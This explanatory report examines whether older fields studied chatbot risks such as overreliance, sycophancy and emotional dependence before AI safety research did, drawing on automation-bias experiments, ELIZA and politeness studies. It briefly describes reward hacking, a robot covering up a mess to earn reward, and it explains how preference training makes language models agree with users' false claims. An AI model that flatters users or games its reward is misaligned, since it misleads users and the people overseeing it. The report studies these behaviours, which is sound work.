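# AI risks that other disciplines studied before AI safety: overreliance, sycophancy, manipulation and emotional dependence

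## The fields involved and what it means to study a risk first

Overreliance, sycophancy, manipulation and emotional dependence are four ways a chatbot can harm its user. Overreliance means acting on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user without good reason. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it, though definitions differ. Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms the person or makes it hard for them to stop using it.

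AI safety researchers took up these risks mostly after 2021. By then, engineers, psychologists and media researchers had spent decades studying how people trust machines and respond to them socially. Whether those older disciplines studied the same risks first is a separate question from whether it would have mattered if AI safety researchers had listened to them, because a finding about airline pilots can be correct and still give a chatbot developer nothing to act on.

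### The older disciplines and their patrons

Human factors is the applied science of how people operate machines and automated systems. It developed in aviation, industry and medicine, and it typically studies trained operators whose mistakes can kill people. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), one of the field's best-known texts, pointed out that automating most of a job leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over suddenly when it fails, with skills that have decayed from lack of use.

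Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies and designs the ways people use computers. According to a short history in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), it began among computer scientists and engineers who favored measurement, and only later absorbed ideas from cognitive science and philosophy. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM that draws on both HCI and human factors, reports that the two fields have taken largely separate paths. AI safety researchers looking for earlier work would therefore have had to search several literatures.

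Social psychologists study how people judge and influence one another, usually by experiment. Media researchers study how television, film and other media affect their audiences. At Stanford in the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, both in the communication department, applied both traditions to computers. They took a rule that people apply to each other and tested whether people also apply it to machines. *Computers Are Social Actors*, a 1992 seminar by Nass, reported that people who evaluate computers follow the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. Paul Dourish's review of *The Media Equation* noted that the project combined the two men's previously separate work on viewers' responses to television and film and users' responses to computers. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) concluded that treating media like real life is common, that everyone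 does it, and that "thinking will not make it go away".

Government and industry paid for some of this research. NASA financed a four-year programme of experiments on automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid's advice, or its silence, instead of checking other information. Linda Skitka's *Automation* is the programme's final report to the agency's Ames Research Center. According to Stanford University News Service's *Social science research influences computer product design*, Microsoft hired Nass and Reeves as consultants for Bob, a 1995 home-computing program with cartoon helpers, and Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq also supported their work.

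Among these funders, NASA wanted fewer errors in the cockpit, while the computer companies wanted products that people would enjoy. John Perry, who directed the Stanford centre that housed the project, said that firms could ignore people's social responses at their peril or "try to figure out ways to exploit it". So a discipline may have studied a phenomenon thoroughly without treating it as a risk, and a claim that it "got there first" has to specify whether it only studied the phenomenon or also treated it as a risk.

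### Funded AI safety

AI safety has no agreed boundary. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, reports a broad range of motives and topics and argues against equating the field with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It proposes treating AI safety as part of technological safety. Under that definition, much of human factors already belongs to AI safety, so it makes little sense to ask which came first. The comparison therefore needs a narrower group, which this report defines by funding. "Funded AI safety" means research on AI risk paid for by philanthropic AI-risk funders, AI companies' safety teams or government AI safety institutes.

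The biggest philanthropic funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, puts the OpenAI Foundation second, with an expected $250 million in 2026. Companies and governments also pool their money, as in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A few funders in the digest now name concerns close to the four risks. The OpenAI Foundation lists AI's impact on young people, and a new German fund lists gradual effects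 on human development and social behaviour.

Early work on AI safety gave priority to other risks. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky set out Open Philanthropy's case for entering the area in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He focused mainly on deliberate misuse of very powerful AI and on accidents in which a highly capable system pursues the wrong goal. He thought neither applied to the AI systems of the day. He gave lower priority to harm from the widespread use of AI because he expected it to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected. His example was job loss, but overreliance and emotional dependence fit the same description. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the area, divided the field into strategic risks, which concern how influential actors respond to advanced AI, and misalignment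 risks, which concern whether AI systems reliably do what people want.

On the technical side the founding agenda was Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning the worries of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about superintelligent machines into problems that engineers could work on. It has five of them, and an imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates each:

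- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route.
- Reward hacking: it covers up a mess, since it earns its reward for seeing none.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check everything it throws away.
- Safe exploration: it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

None of these harms comes from a person believing the robot too readily. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only make recommendations typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", and contrasted them with machines that control industrial processes. This was a reasonable judgment about their example, the speech systems of 2016, but it left out how people use a machine's recommendations, which automation-bias researchers had been studying for years. In their survey of related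 communities, they praise a formal verification of the federal aviation collision avoidance system, but they don't include the research on pilots. They also don't mention human factors or HCI.

Below, "neglected" means only that AI-risk funders spent little on a topic, though others may have spent a good deal. Neglectedness was one of Karnofsky's three criteria for choosing a cause, along with importance and tractability. It gives funders some reason to avoid a subject that NASA or Microsoft already supports.

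### Language models and preference training

A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. At that stage, it continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions well. Developers then use preference training to make the model more likely to produce responses that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

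RLHF starts with comparisons. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every reply a score. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Raters choose reply A and the other reply equally often when their scores are equal, and choose A about 73 percent of the time when it scores one point higher. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

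*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of that last step. Each reply's new probability is its old probability times e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β means that training favours high-scoring replies more strongly.

In a hypothetical case, a user states something false. The original model agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user the rest of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing reply one point more than every correction. With β at 1, agreement rises to about 54 percent, and with β at 3 it reaches about 90 percent. Training has amplified the raters' slight preference for agreement, though nobody asked for a model that flatters. If the original model had agreed only 1 percent of the time, training with β at 1 would have raised agreement to less than 3 percent, which fits the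 finding of Shapira and colleagues that a model confident in its own knowledge is barely affected.

Real scores vary from reply to reply, so the condition is a little looser than in the example. Weak optimization for the score increases agreement with false claims if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Strong optimization can increase it even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing replies have extremely high scores.

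*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses three collections of human judgments to examine how far real raters favour agreement. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreement was the right response. I don't think this contradicts Shapira and colleagues, who found reward gaps favouring agreement on a substantial share of prompts and showed that these gaps shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

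 A lean that exists only in some kinds of conversation can still grow in those conversations.

### The human side and the machine side

Explaining any of the four risks means explaining both why people are susceptible to it and why a trained model behaves as it does. The first requires studying people in a laboratory or in daily life, and the second requires studying models and datasets. Preference training connects the two, because a model can learn to do whatever its raters are susceptible to. Yet Bo and colleagues point out that RLHF uses people's judgments as a training signal and does not study the people themselves.

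A survey of 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, most of them recruited through a single conference, suggests why more research studies AI systems than the people who use them. Researchers in every discipline valued research with human subjects more than they practised it, and they named lack of time and money as the main obstacles. Technical researchers saw less advantage in such research than sociotechnical researchers did. Two anecdotes from the accompanying interviews suggest how large the difference in cost can be. One researcher described a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

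### Scales of priority and adoption

"First" can mean several things, and so can "took up". The levels below keep them apart.

| Scale | Level | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Description | A publication that reports the phenomenon |
| Priority | Measurement | An experiment that shows how often or how strongly it occurs |
| Priority | Explanation | An account of its cause, with evidence |
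| Priority | Remedy | A countermeasure that reduced it in a test |
| Priority | Prediction | An early statement that conversational machines would produce it |
| Adoption | Mention | A passage on the risk in an AI safety paper or list |
| Adoption | Benchmark | A standard test that gives models a score |
| Adoption | Funded programme | Money for a line of research on the risk |
| Adoption | Release test | A check that a developer runs before releasing a model |

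The levels of priority have no fixed order, since a writer can predict something that nobody has measured. Some levels are also more useful in practice than others, because a developer can copy a remedy but can use a bare description only to work out where to look.

Adoption can be uneven across the four risks. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found that 10 of about 18,000 in 2025 dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health, such as loss of skills and addiction, while more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety of some kind. They did not search for sycophancy, so the count is relevant to overreliance and emotional dependence but doesn't show how much sycophancy was studied. One reason they suggest for the gap, which they admit is largely an impression, is that growing dependence shows only across many conversations,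 whereas a banned sentence is visible in a single reply.

Flattery shows why the question of who studied a risk first needs separate answers for the human side and the machine side. In *Social and Natural Interfaces*, a 1997 tutorial for software designers at the main HCI conference, Nass and Reeves of Stanford asked "When should computers flatter a user?" and promised experimental results and design advice. Communication researchers had therefore measured how people respond to a computer's flattery some 25 years before chatbots became common, although they taught flattery as a design choice. They had no machine behavior to explain, because programmers wrote whatever praise the computer gave. Starting in 2022, machine-learning researchers were the first to measure sycophancy in trained language models and to trace it to preference training.

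## Automation bias, complacency and overreliance

By the late 1990s human factors researchers had named overreliance, measured it in experiments and tested several remedies. Their subjects were pilots, plant operators and students at simulators, and the machines gave them short, specific instructions. Chatbots give paragraphs of advice on almost any subject, so some of the older findings apply to them better than others.

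### How the three notions differ

Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. In her 1983 paper, Bainbridge described process plants where an operator's main job was to confirm that the automatic controls were working. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the controls instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log was one traditional way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

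Bainbridge saw a harder problem than boredom. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Amodei and colleagues raised a related problem 33 years later, which they called scalable oversight, but they were concerned with training a system rather than running one.

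Later researchers used the term "automation complacency" for the lapse in watching, in which people monitor a system less because it usually works, typically while something else needs their attention. Automation bias means relying on an aid instead of checking when making a decision, and it can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no alert, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift from its altitude although the altimeter shows the drift. A commission error is following an aid's instruction although other instruments contradict it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent did. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the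 same mistake.

Overreliance covers both automation bias and complacency. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is their word for overreliance, which they linked to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without regard for how well people will then perform, which can lead operators to misuse or disuse the automation.

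Disuse often begins with false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley blamed on designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1 percent of the checks with no fault. In 1,000 checks it will sound about 11 times, and about 10 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will miss the real fault.

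In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguished trust in a machine from reliance on it. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine, since an operator may trust an autopilot but lack the time to engage it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much, and when it malfunctioned they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators had too little trust in automated controllers and rejected ones that could have helped them.

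Lee and See also described the functional specificity of trust, which is high when a person's trust varies with the capability of each of a machine's functions. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally for a translation and for a drug dose has low specificity. Their trust may match the chatbot's average reliability but be wrong for both tasks.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention is central to why people fail to check automation. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. They found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

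In a later experiment, expertise only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Because the AI was fictitious, these figures show how doctors respond to advice they believe is algorithmic, but not how often a working product would mislead them.

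*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examined the causes of these errors. Participants ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, between 21 and 75 percent of participants had made a commission error, meaning they accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked every reading needed to verify it. Few participants who did check every reading accepted the wrong diagnosis, which suggests that the main cause is a lack of attention rather than too much trust. The paper's second experiment suggested that people can make commission errors in three ways: they check too little, they see the contrary reading but discount it, or they look at it without taking it in.

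Jovchevski and colleagues draw a moral distinction between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, a person does not consult contrary evidence within reach. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and defers to the machine anyway. The paper also cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in single tasks, such as the computerised reading of heart traces, where nothing else competed for attention. Divided attention therefore cannot fully explain the bias.

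### The NASA flight-simulation experiments

The NASA-funded research programme showed unusually clearly how an imperfect aid affects performance. In the first of the five studies in her final report, Skitka had 80 undergraduates use a flight simulator, one at a time. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

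Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65 percent accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59 percent.) On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

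Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students. Skitka reports the totals and the scores on the 88 events that the aid handled properly. The middle row below is the total minus the score on those events.

| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
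| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid prevented many ordinary lapses, because busy students responded to its announcements when they would otherwise have missed a gauge. But it also replaced their own scanning of the instruments, so when it failed there was often no other check. The benefit per event was small but applied to 88 events, while the harm was about four times as large per event but applied to only 12. If people kept relying on the aid to the same degree, it would stop raising the total number of correct responses once it was right on fewer than about 80 percent of events.

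A total also weights every event equally. If each failure in the middle row had been twice as serious as a failure in the first, the aid would have done more harm than good. The comparison is somewhat biased against the aid, since unaided students had no false instructions to resist, but those instructions are also how the aid created a new kind of error.

When Skitka asked the students how many events the aid announced, their average guess was about 81 percent, well below the true figure. So people can rely too much on a machine even while underestimating it, which is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events.

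Skitka's second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor and did two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. One group learned that they could verify the aid's directives, and another learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

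Neither the second crew member nor the prompt made a difference to either kind of error, and ordering students to verify did not significantly reduce errors. Students who had the errors explained to them followed an average of 2.59 of six false directives, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could verify. The explanation did not help students catch events that the aid missed. A forewarned student can be suspicious of a false directive but gets no signal when the aid misses an event.

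### Measuring reliance

Two rates describe how well someone uses advice. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice they accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice they reject. Skitka's first group accepted an average of 3.92 of six wrong directives, or 65 percent. They failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events that the aid handled properly, so their underreliance rate was at most 6 percent. Both rates are necessary because a person who ignores every suggestion has an overreliance rate of zero but may make worse decisions than people who accept some wrong advice.

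Agreement with a machine is a poor measure of overreliance, since people may have already reached the same answer themselves. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking for people's own answers first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did so with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw answers from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and then kept or changed their own.

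Chanda and colleagues counted only the decisions in which CORA's advice could matter. In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of them, an overreliance rate of 35 percent. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physician failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them, an underreliance rate of 36 percent. As in the flight simulator, average accuracy rose, here from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, even though some people gave up correct judgments.

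Where the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

Someone who estimates 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight measures how far people move toward the advice, but whether they should have moved depends on how good the advice was.

All these measures are hard to apply to a user who asks a chatbot a question, gets a correct answer and acts on it without checking. The user accepted no wrong advice, so the overreliance rate does not change. This is also not automation bias on Jovchevski and colleagues' account, which requires available evidence against the machine's output. It may still be complacency, which describes how people monitor, whatever the outcome.

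When a user accepts a chatbot's correct answer without checking it, whether that is overreliance depends on the definition. Researchers commonly define overreliance as adopting wrong output, which excludes this case. Here it means acting on output more than its reliability warrants, so the answer depends on the stakes. Suppose the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time on such questions and a check takes two minutes. If a mistake would waste ten minutes, skipping the check loses half a minute on average, so checking isn't worthwhile. If a mistake would waste ten hours, skipping the check loses 30 minutes on average, and the user has over-relied even though the answer was correct.

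This definition makes overreliance harder to measure, because a researcher has to know how reliable the system is on that type of question and observe whether the person checked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues showing that people's behaviour during a conversation with a language model contains signs of overreliance, some of which do not show in the final result of the task.

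### What changes with language models

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) brought research on overreliance from older disciplines to AI developers. The group included researchers at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They drew on Parasuraman and Riley's distinction between misuse and disuse, the distinction between trust and reliance, and psychologists' experiments on how people take advice from one another. Limited time and mental effort lead people to accept an aid's output without checking it, and this applies to chatbot users too.

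Ibrahim and colleagues argued that the old ways of measuring reliance no longer work for language models, for three reasons. First, users refine their questions over a conversation, and the model may shape how they frame a problem long before it gives any advice to accept or reject. Second, replies are long and can mix correct and incorrect statements, so a user may adopt the argument but reject the recommendation. Third, people use one model for everything, including questions such as marriage advice, where they have no equivalent of the instruments a pilot uses to check an autopilot. For such uses, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcomes, including whether users achieved their goals and how they fared.

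Language models also give false cues about their reliability that a failed plant gauge did not give. They write fluently and often confidently whether or not they are correct, they can imitate an expert's citations, and they tend to agree with the user. Their human-like manner leads people to rate their competence higher.

Ibrahim and colleagues considered the objection that overreliance will fade as models improve, and replied that the remaining errors will be harder to detect because the output around them will be more convincing. Bainbridge had similarly argued that the most successful automated industrial plants, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Skitka's figures support part of the objection, since a more reliable aid gives people fewer chances to follow it into error, but they also show how badly people can do when the aid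 is wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little evidence of widespread overreliance on language models, which they attributed partly to a lack of suitable measures. Newer experiments have supplied some measures. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn over several conversations how far to trust an assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard, and students in an earlier trial got 47 percent of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to measure how that record affected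 its influence.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a helpful record persuaded them 67 percent of the time and those with an unhelpful record 21 percent. Without that feedback, the helpful assistants lost their advantage and persuaded participants 38 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the unhelpful ones. Participants did not recognize unhelpful assistants from their false arguments alone. They could not look anything up, so it would be unfair to call all of this automation bias, but people who ask a chatbot about something they don't understand are often in a similar position.

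Jones and colleagues also found that reliance started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. This fits a 2012 result from Manzey and colleagues, who found that failures of a fault-finding aid changed people's behaviour more than its good performance did. But a plant operator usually finds out that a diagnosis was wrong when the alarm keeps sounding, while a chatbot user may never find out. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, this time with feedback, participants trusted language-model advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

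The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could also consider the sources that CORA cited. These citations seemed to work as intended when a physician was wrong and CORA was right. The physician adopted CORA's answer 77 percent of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34 percent otherwise. But when CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support and in only 8 of 23 with it. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves decided which citations counted as support, so some may have found a source convincing because they already found the answer convincing. Even so, the result is awkward for developers who offer citations as a safeguard, because a user who checks them carelessly may become more confident in a mistake.

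Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which the researchers checked physicians' notes for automation bias. They reasoned that if doctors were copying PreA's assessments, notes from consultations that used it would differ recognisably from the others. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that doctors were not copying the assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence about the error that Chanda and colleagues measured, because accepting a few wrong suggestions among many sound ones would hardly change the notes overall.

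### Remedies and their costs

Warnings are the simplest remedy, but they have the poorest record. Skitka's "Verify" prompt had no effect on students using a simulator in the 1990s. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial of the modern equivalent whose title, "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail", states the result. Because the same notice appears with every answer, it doesn't tell users which answers to doubt.

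Information about a particular answer reduces overreliance more effectively. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which people over-relied less when the system communicated its uncertainty. The stated uncertainty has to be accurate, however, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that current models cannot express it reliably. Some researchers find that explanations reduce overreliance, while others find no such benefit. CORA's citations suggest that these findings differ partly because supporting material can either expose a bad answer or make it look sound.

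Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Psychologists call these techniques cognitive forcing functions, and the simplest is to require people to give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found less overreliance than with explanations alone. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that competes for users has a reason not to adopt them.

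Committing to an answer first does not completely protect people from overreliance. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct ones. Answering first also takes time. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer. Answering first would defeat the purpose of asking a chatbot to draft an email. It makes more sense for a diagnosis, where the person already has the expertise to form a view and an error has serious consequences.

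Another option is to let people see the aid fail during training. In the studies that Manzey and colleagues reviewed, participants who had seen such failures were less inclined to accept the aid's diagnoses without checking them. But Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone raised its failure rate artificially to keep them alert. Practice sessions that participants know are practice seem a reasonable compromise. Feedback after each decision worked in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but it requires someone who knows the right answer, and often nobody does in the settings where people most need help.

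A designer might instead have the machine do less, such as supplying an analysis and leaving the decision to the user. Manzey and colleagues describe a test by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Inaccurate information hurt their performance more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. But in Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did, so this remedy is not dependable. Some of the benefit of automation is also lost, because performance generally improved with more automation when the aid was right.

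Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Skitka's training came close to testing whether such awareness helps. Students who knew about the tendency followed fewer wrong directives, though still an average of 2.59 out of six, and overlooked as many events as the other students. Awareness is therefore worth requiring, but overseers will still need another way to catch what the system misses.

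The duty covers high-risk uses, so most everyday conversations with a chatbot fall outside it. It will also take effect later than planned. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly give the EU more time. The human-oversight requirements are unchanged for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that providers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before.

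## Treating machines as people

Research on automation mostly treats the machine as a tool. A pilot can rely too much on an autopilot without thinking that it understands him. Chatbot users, however, often attribute human traits such as feeling, understanding or intention to the machine, which is called anthropomorphism. This is one explanation for several risks. Someone who thinks a chatbot understands the question has a reason to accept its answer, and someone who thinks it has opinions and affections has a reason to value its praise or miss its company. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of people writing with an artificial agent, cites research that links a social bond with a language model to both trust in invented information and emotional dependence.

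The difficulty is that people often behave towards machines much as they do towards one another while insisting that they know the difference.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how it worked. The program scanned the user's sentence for keywords listed in a script and chose the one with the highest rank. Each keyword had patterns for taking a sentence apart and templates for reassembling it. In "It seems that you hate me", one pattern found "you" and "me" and isolated whatever was between them. The template put "What makes you think I" before that fragment and "you" after it, producing "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have done the same with any other verb. When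 it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier.

The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without appearing stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight, and Weizenbaum pointed out that they were supplying these themselves.

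Weizenbaum found some users very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Others knew it was a program and confided in it anyway. In an often repeated story, his secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs. In 1966 he had already warned that people were making more and more important decisions in response to computer output, and that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment that deserves belief. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. He took no measurements, but he predicted overreliance on conversational machines 17 years before Bainbridge's paper on automation.

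Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, was fairly relaxed about what the illusion meant. He argued that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of a conversation, and that absolute understanding is impossible for humans as well as machines. He was much more severe in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he wrote that even a short exposure to a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people, and objected to psychiatrists who hoped to automate therapy. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, whatever computers might become able to do.

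### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass added experiments to Weizenbaum's anecdotes. Their 1996 book drew on 35 studies, including one on flattery. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does, and the best-known study tested whether people would show the same politeness to a computer that asked about its own performance.

Twenty-two people, all daily computer users, came to a laboratory one at a time. A plain black-and-white screen showed them 20 facts about Americans, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and they reported how much they already knew about each. They believed that their answers would determine which facts came next, but everyone saw the same ones. The computer then gave them a test, marked it and displayed praise for its own teaching, which made the polite response obvious. Participants then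 answered questions about the computer's performance, half of them on the same machine and half on a second one across the room.

The people who stayed at the first machine gave it higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly". Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if politeness was hiding differences of opinion. The result was the same in a second version, where a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer. In a third version, the computers spoke, and participants gave their ratings to the voice that had taught them, to a different voice on another computer, or on paper. The pattern was the same, and speech made people no more polite than text did. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes the design slightly differently, as two studies of 30 people, one with text and one with voice, each comparing all three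 ways of answering.

Every participant in the first experiment denied having changed an answer to be polite. Reeves and Nass dismissed these denials because they held that social responses are unconscious. They also considered whether people had really been polite to the programmer. Nobody reported thinking of one, and those who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so they had equal reason to be polite at either. Nor did anyone report playing make-believe. Reeves and Nass were somewhat inconsistent in accepting participants' denials of these rival explanations but not their denials of politeness. The point about the shared programmer is stronger, since it depends less on people's insight into their own motives.

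### Responding without believing

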